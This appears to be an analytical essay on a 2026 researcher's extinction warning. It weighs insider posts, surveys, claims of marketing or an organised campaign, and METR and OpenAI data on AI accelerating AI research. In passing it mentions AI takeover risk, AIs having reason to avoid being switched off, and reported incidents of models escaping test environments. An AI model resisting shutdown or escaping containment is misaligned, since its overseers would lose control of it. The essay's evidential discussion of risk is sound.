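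People who believed the warning were probably more likely to post about it than people who didn't. Someone who thinks that everyone might die has an urgent reason to speak, and Wang's post ended with "Please look up!" Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little to gain from publicly contradicting colleagues. But believers also had reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee's post about extinction was bound to cause trouble. The posts are therefore a poor guide to how common the belief is, and they seem more likely to overstate it than to understate it.

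Zeteo's editors narrowed the selection further by setting out to list nine AI experts warning that AI could kill everyone, so the list would have left out any insiders who disagreed, however many there were.

The posts were not independent of each other. According to the timestamps Zeteo preserves, Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about extinction. Wolfe posted about three hours later, quoting Hubinger rather than Coxon. Wang and Thomas posted later the same day, when the story was already in the news. Lichtenberg compares the wider reaction to an information cascade, in which people copy a view because so many others have visibly adopted it, and warns that a cascade can make agreement look far more widespread than it is.

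Researchers who had thought about the subject for years are unlikely to have acquired their beliefs from X overnight. Turner's job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. But the earlier posts could easily have made it less risky to speak. Once the head of alignment science at Anthropic has written that AI could kill all humans, a more junior colleague risks much less by agreeing. The economist Timur Kuran, who developed the related idea of an availability cascade with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, also studied how people hide unpopular opinions until others reveal theirs. If that happened here, more people at the labs were afraid before September than their silence suggested, though the burst of posts may have made the number seem larger than it was.

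Several insiders also described their colleagues, which partly solves the problem, because one insider can report on dozens of people who never post anything. Turner wrote of "many researchers". Wang wrote of "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and this account is particularly useful because it covers two companies. Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Coxon told the BBC that the people still at the labs were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

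But witnesses mostly know people like themselves. A safety researcher who spends time with other safety researchers could easily think everyone holds a view that engineers in the same building have never considered. This objection applies less to Coxon, who worked in pretraining and thought that many people at OpenAI had not considered the stakes. It is also hard to infer a probability from someone's fear, because even a 2% chance of dying with one's whole family within ten years would frighten most people.

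Reporters have heard similar things outside X. Axios's journalists wrote on 9 September that they had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, starting well before the thread, and that these people had sounded "increasingly spooked". The sources are anonymous, though, and people who talk to journalists are also self-selected.

Some of the people building AI disagree with claims like Coxon's. Well before his thread, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI apparently put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. That doesn't necessarily mean he thought advanced AI was harmless. He might have expected no AI to match the best human experts by 2032, or thought that an AI could seize power without killing everyone. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was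 "complete B.S."

### The "last six months" remark

A far more dramatic story about Anthropic's staff circulated in October 2026. Tommy Shaughnessy, host of the Delphi Podcast, was interviewing Michael Arrington, founder of the technology news site TechCrunch, when he reportedly said that a researcher at Anthropic had talked of "enjoying my last six months", and that most of the researcher's colleagues agreed. The line is sometimes credited to Arrington instead.

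Taken literally, six months from October 2026 would mean April 2027, far earlier than Hubinger's ten years or Coxon's end of the decade. That is also hard to reconcile with Hubinger's view that present models carry little risk.

The report is weak evidence. Shaughnessy did not name the researcher, so nobody can ask what the person meant. "My last six months" could mean the last months of life on Earth, of ordinary life before AI changes everything, or of human researchers being useful, which is a common worry in a company whose AI writes much of its code. It could also be a joke. The claim about most colleagues is weaker still, because it is one person's impression of other people's views, passed on to an audience by somebody else. A small change in the retelling, such as "most people I know" becoming "most colleagues", would make a big difference.

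The remark would also probably have reached the public even if it was not typical. In a company with thousands of employees, a well-connected podcast host could easily meet someone who talked like this, even if only one employee in a hundred did.

Hubinger's post is much better evidence than the podcast remark, which doesn't firmly establish even one person's opinion. He wrote the post himself, under his own name and with a known position, and staked his reputation on it. Anyone can read his exact words, including the "personally" that many reporters dropped. When people misunderstood him, he explained that he didn't mean present models. The post still shows only what one senior researcher thinks.

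### What surveys found

A good survey avoids most of these problems, because the researchers who run it choose whom to ask. The best known is by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. The team published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

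Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three ways, with each participant seeing only one version:

- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
- The chance of the same outcome within the next 100 years. The median was again 5%, with a mean of 14.4%.
- The chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome. The median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

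The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median is the better figure for journalists who want the opinion of a typical researcher.

The answers also depended on the wording. The median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. This is probably because describing a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Participants also gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Answers this unstable are not precise measurements, and there is no reason to think that Hubinger's 10% is more stable.

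The survey nevertheless shows that the basic worry was common well beyond Anthropic. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of participants gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, describes "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" as some of the most extreme views of AI risk, but in 2023 it was quite ordinary for people who publish AI research to give a moderate probability to something that bad when the question set no deadline.

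Hubinger's view looks much less ordinary with a deadline. If the median participant's 5% over 100 years were spread evenly, it would come to about 0.5% over ten years, roughly a twentieth of Hubinger's figure. This comparison is rough, because participants may have expected most of the risk to come early or late. Their estimates also covered permanent disempowerment, so the gap would be larger for extinction alone. But they answered less than a year after ChatGPT became famous, and many must have changed their minds since.

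A smaller survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), helps to explain why researchers disagree. Of the 111 AI experts Field questioned, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which include outcomes much less severe than everyone dying. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried participants tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

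Neither survey shows what share of a frontier lab's staff agrees with Coxon. Grace and colleagues chose people by where they had published, so some lab employees may have taken part, but their main results don't separate those employees from university researchers. Much of the most important work at the labs also never appears at a conference. No one seems to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at Anthropic or OpenAI about Coxon's claim or anything close to it. Such a survey wouldn't need to be large. If 200 randomly chosen employees answered anonymously, the result would normally be within about seven percentage points of the true share.

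### Some, many or most

It is beyond reasonable doubt that some of the people building AI believe at least that it could kill everyone. Current employees have said so publicly under their own names.

"Many" is well supported for Anthropic. Marks, Wang and Coxon, who did different jobs, all describe the fear as common there, and Axios's reporters had heard much the same from their own sources. There are far fewer witnesses for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Coxon thought the belief was less widespread at OpenAI.

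Whether "most" is right depends on how strong a belief Coxon had in mind. Half of the AI researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' general question in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It would be surprising if people at Anthropic, which tells applicants about these dangers, were less worried, so most of them probably believe that AI could eventually cause an outcome that bad. But there is no good evidence that most of them, or most people at any other lab, see a serious chance of it by the end of the decade. Even Hubinger, the only one of the eight to give a number, gave it for a period that runs to 2036.

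Coxon's sentence would have been accurate if he had written that many of the people building AI, especially at Anthropic, earnestly believe that it could kill us all, and that some of them think it could happen within a few years.

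## Whether the warning was marketing or a campaign

Many people at the labs share Coxon's fear, but that doesn't settle why he made it public as he did. Some critics said that talk of extinction advertises AI, and that Coxon's warning came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Others said he was part of a planned operation by effective altruists. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its members treat AI risk as a priority. The two charges conflict, because the first makes Coxon a promoter of Anthropic and the second an opponent who had infiltrated it.

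### Extinction as advertising

According to the advertising charge, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Investors and customers pay for powerful AI, so a warning that it could kill everyone might raise the value of the companies that sell it.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a political version of this argument about the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI development, which Elon Musk supported. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. According to the article, talk of future dangers let AI companies make the present ones look smaller and claim that only they could control what they had built. It says Musk had done something similar in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system,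 to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. The argument is about what companies and their owners gain, so it could be true of Musk without explaining anything about an employee who has just resigned.

Anthropic also had more to gain from looking careful than from looking dangerous. Months before the thread, *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, an episode of WNYC's radio programme On the Media, covered the company's campaign to position itself as the "good guy" of AI. In it, the technology journalist Brian Merchant discussed how the image seemed to be paying off in a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A departing researcher's statement that the company isn't acting responsibly did not help that image, and neither did its head of alignment science adding that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's later praise of Anthropic in interviews would have been much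 better publicity, but far fewer people saw it.

Coxon anticipated the charge in the thread, where he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives tone down their fears for the press. If executives do this, it counts against the advertising theory, since a company using extinction to sell AI would have reason to exaggerate the danger in public. But the claim depends on Coxon's word, so it can't help show that he is honest.

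### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon's finances are better evidence. He left Anthropic two months before the first shares he received as part of his pay would have vested, or become his to keep, so he lost them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios.

If Coxon had waited, his shares would have vested in about the second week of November, shortly before Anthropic listed on the 19th. He could have kept them and posted the same seven messages just as investors were deciding what to pay. Nobody in September could be sure of the date, but everyone knew a listing was coming, and someone who wanted to profit from a higher share price would have stayed for it.

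Economists call this kind of action a costly signal, meaning something a sincere person might do but a pretender would find too expensive. A ten-year guarantee is a costly signal that a washing machine is reliable, because a manufacturer whose machines broke in their second year would lose a lot of money honoring it. Similarly, a researcher who thinks Anthropic is risking everyone's lives may be willing to lose some shares, but someone pretending to think so for money has no reason to give up money first.

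The strength of the signal depends on how much it cost him, and Axios doesn't give a value for the shares. Coxon also still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for most of three years, so the loss may have mattered less to him than to a colleague with no other savings. Gizmodo also pointed out that he would have more career options than he'd had a week earlier. But he could hardly have counted on that if, as Lambert believes, nobody expected the thread to spread so far.

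Coxon's OpenAI equity leaves room for a weaker form of the advertising charge. His comments to Axios covered only Anthropic's valuation. If talk of extinction makes all AI companies look more valuable, his OpenAI shares would benefit, and they might also benefit if Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, its main competitor. But someone trying to raise OpenAI's share price would have written a very different thread. Coxon was also harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic in his interviews, and the temporary ban he said might be necessary would limit the growth that makes both companies' shares valuable.

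The Anthropic employees who backed him had more at stake. Drake Thomas mentioned his own equity, and the others very probably had some too. A hypothetical employee with $5 million in shares would gain or lose $50,000 with every 1% change in the price. Employees had a financial reason to post about extinction if they thought it would raise the share price. If they thought it would lower the price, they were risking their own money to speak, which makes their posts costly signals.

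Thomas's statement that he would give up his equity for a slightly better chance of survival is weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because nobody could accept the offer and he still had his shares after posting it. He did take a risk by openly agreeing with a critic of his employer shortly before the company went public.

### What happened to the listing

Observers at the time mostly thought the warning would hurt Anthropic. The Information described Hubinger's post as "potentially complicating" the listing. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, argued that Anthropic's safety image was part of what it was selling to investors, so credible insiders who contradicted it could become a business problem. If Anthropic's staff agreed, their posts were against their financial interests.

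The listing went ahead on 19 November 2026. Shortly after the thread, ContentGrip had cited a Wall Street Journal report that put a possible valuation at about $2 trillion, roughly twice the figure from earlier in the year.

That figure doesn't show how the thread affected the price, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. Economists can estimate the effect of news on a listed company by comparing the change in its share price over the next few hours with the change in the rest of the market. But Anthropic had no public share price in September, and by November investors had ten more weeks of news to consider. The figure is consistent both with the warning having worked as advertising and with investors having ignored it. The listing shows only that the warning did not do enough damage to stop it.

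Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for what Coxon did. The accusation is more plausible against AI companies, which can profit from fear of their products even if their staff sincerely share it.

### Goertzel's case against Coxon

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and is trying to build it, made the most detailed case that the warning was a planned operation. A week after the thread, he wrote that he had at first taken the story more or less at face value. After looking into Coxon's past, he concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had entered the industry and then chosen when to go public, with help from a network of effective altruists. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher who won a silver medal at the International Mathematical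 Olympiad, and that his fear seems "heartfelt".

Goertzel's case starts with Coxon's life before OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London institution that teaches people how to change politics with technology and has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship for work on the long-term future from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose money supports much of the EA movement. Goertzel puts the amount at $20,159, citing the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but he also calls the exact figure "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

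The fellowship is weak evidence of Coxon's opinions, since an organisation's fellows don't all necessarily share its funder's views. But if he received the scholarship, he had probably thought about these dangers before he worked on a frontier model, because a foundation would be unlikely to give a long-term future scholarship to someone with no interest in the subject.

Goertzel adds that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, has for years encouraged talented people to join AI labs and change them from within. He concludes that Coxon was following this "playbook" and that the timing of his resignation was probably no coincidence. He offers no message, plan or witness showing that anyone sent Coxon to a lab or told him when to leave. The advice was public and thousands of people must have read it, so a career that fits it could easily have another explanation, such as the high pay and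 interesting mathematics that would also attract a Cambridge mathematician to OpenAI.

Coxon's job also fits the theory badly. He spent three years on pretraining, which makes models more capable and so hastens the arrival of the systems he says he fears. An activist who wanted to change a lab from within would more likely have chosen safety or policy. Goertzel could reply that a pretraining researcher makes a more convincing witness, as the reaction to the thread showed. But if the theory fits either choice of job, Coxon's choice isn't evidence for it.

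Goertzel also cites Coxon's plans. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which Goertzel describes as advocacy. Coxon was open about this, and wanting to campaign after leaving a job doesn't show that he took it to campaign.

Moskovitz's money makes it harder to combine the two charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. It also described an accusation that the movement promotes regulation that would favour the company. The investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, called the movement the "Doomer Industrial Complex". But a thread accusing Anthropic of gambling with everyone's lives, posted just before the company's listing, would be a strange way for the movement's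 donors to enrich themselves through Anthropic.

Goertzel's research still matters for how to weigh Coxon's fear. If a researcher who was relaxed about AI became terrified after seeing what OpenAI and Anthropic were building, that would be good evidence that they were building something terrifying. Someone who was already worried in 2022 could have become just as alarmed after seeing much less. Coxon's thread doesn't say when he began to worry. Readers who assumed that his job had converted him probably gave his fear more weight than it deserves.

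### Who arranged the publicity

Coxon planned the launch to some extent, because he gave The Wall Street Journal its exclusive before he posted. Lambert calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" and says it was not a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance, perhaps that morning in group chats, and asked them to share the thread, which Lambert considers normal practice. He adds that the launch looked like a well-executed campaign because the podcaster Joe Rogan released an interview the same day with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

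Lambert's main reason for rejecting a conspiracy is that nobody, including Coxon, knew the thread would go viral. That is a good reason to think nobody planned the size of the reaction, but it doesn't rule out a planned launch. People often run publicity campaigns without knowing whether they will succeed.

The newsletter Obsolete similarly argues that no "astroturf" campaign, meaning one that pays people to imitate a spontaneous public movement, could get over 100 million views on X in a day. If it could, the newsletter jokes, the AI industry would have a much better image. It cites an influencer campaign by marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future. The agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. The super PAC had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though OpenAI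 says it has no corporate affiliation with either group. The agencies also approached Taylor Lorenz, who exposed the scheme in WIRED and later became one of Coxon's harshest critics. This is convincing evidence that nobody bought Coxon's audience, but a movement could still have helped him reach the first few thousand readers, who then spread the warning without being paid.

On 24 September the technology outlet Pirate Wires published a more specific accusation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted it on the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source with "direct knowledge" said the firm had also booked interviews, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement, for Nate Soares, who campaigns to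 stop the development of superintelligence. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation.

If DEY. became involved only after the thread, its work is not evidence of who planned the warning. Coxon was suddenly in high demand as a guest, and many people in that position would accept help with scheduling. The Fox News host Bret Baier had him on his podcast two days after the thread, according to Markey (2026), in *One on One*. The claim about Soares points to earlier involvement, because the firm could not have arranged overlapping interviews without knowing that Coxon was about to go public, but that claim comes from one anonymous source.

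The reported denial is potentially more damaging than the bookings. A whistleblower can properly hire a publicist or accept free help from one. Falsely denying that help would be dishonest, and Coxon asks readers to trust his account of private conversations they can't check. The denial may have been true when he made it. Coxon does not appear to have answered the Pirate Wires story in public.

Coxon told WIRED why he thought his warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. "I think it's basically a question of timing", he said, and pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from their test environments. This explains the thread's success but doesn't show that he chose the date for effect.

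On this evidence, Coxon arranged press coverage in advance and may well have had help from AI safety advocates. Nobody has shown that the EA movement directed him. Lambert's description fits the known facts better than Goertzel's, but if the Pirate Wires report is accurate, the launch was more organised than Lambert supposed.

### Six weeks or four months

Coxon's opponents also pointed to how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Goertzel notes that reports ranged from six weeks to four months. Four months is better supported, since it is Coxon's own figure and fits what he said about his shares. Both statements come from him, so the match shows only that his story is consistent, but a reporter could easily check a start date, and he had little reason to lie about it.

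The difference hardly affects his authority on the pace of AI progress, which comes mainly from his years at OpenAI. It matters more for what he said about Anthropic. In four months a new employee can read the internal debates and hear what colleagues fear, but can't see how the company behaves over several generations of models. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed his claim that its staff take the danger seriously, but his claim that Anthropic had not compromised on safety depends on only four months of observation.

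### What a motive can show

A person's motives affect how far to trust their testimony, but not whether their argument is sound, because other people can examine its premises for themselves. Suppose a surveyor who earns commission from a roofing company says your roof is about to collapse. You would be foolish to take his word for it, but if he shows you a photograph of a cracked beam, the beam is cracked regardless of his commission.

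Coxon's thread contains both testimony and arguments. He reports that executives are more frightened in private and that Anthropic's staff feel trapped in a race. If he turned out to be a dishonest activist, readers should believe these reports less, though they would still have the posts that his colleagues wrote under their own names. He also argues that AI will soon improve itself, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble. These arguments would be just as strong if an anonymous account had posted them or if Coxon had been paid to write them.

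Motives can still help readers spot what someone may have left out. A campaigner is likely to choose facts that help the cause, and Coxon's thread omitted his view that Anthropic was much more responsible than OpenAI, though he shared it freely with reporters. His critics deserve the same scrutiny. Goertzel wants to build AGI and would lose if governments banned it. That is a good reason to check his account of Coxon's past, but not to dismiss an argument like Lambert's that self-improvement will be slower than the labs expect.

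## Whether AI will soon improve itself beyond human ability

Coxon predicted that frontier labs would soon have systems able to "hack anything" and "revolutionise any field overnight", and that the labs were heading for AI that improves itself. When he resigned, outsiders had little to check this against except a run of impressive results. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published measurements of how fast AI research is moving. Most of them suggest he was right that it is speeding up, but they don't show how long that will last.

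### How the loop works

Most AI research is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, trains a small model to test it, studies the result and picks the next experiment. If the change works, the lab uses it in its next large model.

A better AI model can do more of the work of developing AI, so the lab finds improvements faster. The next model is better and can do even more. Every frontier lab already has a weak version of this loop, because its engineers write code with the company's own models. In the full version, AI would do nearly all the research, and each generation could arrive sooner than the last.

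Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. A more capable model has to supply more research labour, the labour has to increase the lab's total research effort, and the effort has to produce a more capable model. Each link can be weak:

- People may still have to do part of the job. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works twice as fast, and no faster until AI takes over something else.
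- Experiments need computing power. A lab with enough chips for 100 experiments a week can't run more by adding AI researchers, although better researchers would choose the 100 more wisely.
- Ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

### Speeding up or slowing down

A small model with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose that whenever AI's capability doubles, the lab's research effort grows by a factor of 1.5. It doesn't double, because the number of chips for experiments hasn't changed. Suppose also that the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work as the last. It will then take 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

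6 × (1 − 0.8^n) ÷ (1 − 0.8) months,

which gets closer and closer to 30 months but never reaches it. Taken literally, capability becomes infinite after two and a half years. That can't happen, so something would have to run out first, such as chips, electricity or improvements left to find.

If the next doubling takes 1.8 times as much work, it will take 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2 times as long as the last one, so progress slows even though AI is helping just as much.

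| Doublings | Months if each takes 0.8 times as long as the last | Months if each takes equally long | Months if each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 24 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 60 | 155.8 |

Ten doublings make a system about 1,000 times as capable, on whatever scale the lab uses. That takes a little over two years in the fast case and 13 years in the slow one. But after two doublings the two cases are less than three months apart, so a lab with a year of noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. The ratio also needn't stay constant. Progress could speed up for several doublings and then slow when the lab runs short of chips.

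### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

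METR relied mainly on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on about twice the earlier pace, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, and many of the tests have clear right answers.

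*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. Still, METR is an outside evaluator with access to internal data, which makes it a much better source on this than a resigning employee, and its conclusion agrees with Coxon's.

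A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs began to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete similarly went from doubling every seven months to doubling about every three and a half. AI was doing little AI research at that time. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

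The doubling at Anthropic came on top of that earlier acceleration, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024. Looking only at released models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was another single jump and that the trend was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

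### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the pace. Capability grows both because labs use more computing power and because they find better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

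Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute, going twice as fast takes four times the labour, and going three times as fast takes nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra's best guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, which is consistent with that guess, though people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence.

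Thomas Kwa, also of METR, made a more cautious calculation based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argued in July that coding agents alone must therefore be making individual researchers more than twice as productive. His figure is much lower than eight because much of the extra code is worth less than the code people would have written anyway. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

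Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps by itself. But a shortage of computing power could still stop the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

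His distinction matters for Coxon's argument because even if the loop stalled soon after full automation, a lab could still make several years' progress in one year, which might be enough to exceed human ability in many fields.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI was contributing much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

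### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment. This is an important counterexample because it shows that a lab can have AI write most of its code without progressing significantly faster.

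In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Perhaps things changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October report is better evidence because it included measurements.

OpenAI's data cover pretraining, which is Coxon's field. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, explaining that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where it stood. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls this record the key to understanding AI's progress. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is equal to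 that of a choice among ten equally likely options.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Coxon was still at OpenAI in February, so he very probably saw this change long before the public did.

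The improvement may have had little to do with AI doing research, though. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas all at once and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. If gw is right, the improvement should slow down again when the backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI is driving it.

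Pretraining loss also leaves out a lot, including the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. According to the same post, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

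If capability can rise while loss stays flat, loss might also fall without a matching rise in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about this gap. OpenAI's loss has departed from its old trend, but the ECI and another capability index have stayed on theirs. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use a longer answer. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence of better pretraining but weak evidence of a feedback loop.

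### Whether AI can choose the right experiment

Writing code faster doesn't help a lab much if it is short of chips for experiments. But a researcher who chooses better experiments needs to run fewer, so good judgement can partly replace computing power.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new, open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that coding skill didn't affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as those best attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio was 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the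 experts, but perhaps only slightly.

The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The final scores, however, show no change of trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout, so the three-month figure alone makes progress look more sudden than it was. Both trends can hold because, when extra experiments bring only small gains, a model that scores slightly higher can match an expert's result with far less computing power.

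TasteVal gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Fable 5 came out in June and newer models may do better, but choosing what to work on was still a weakness in August.

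### Shorter forecasts

Forecasters responded quickly to these results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

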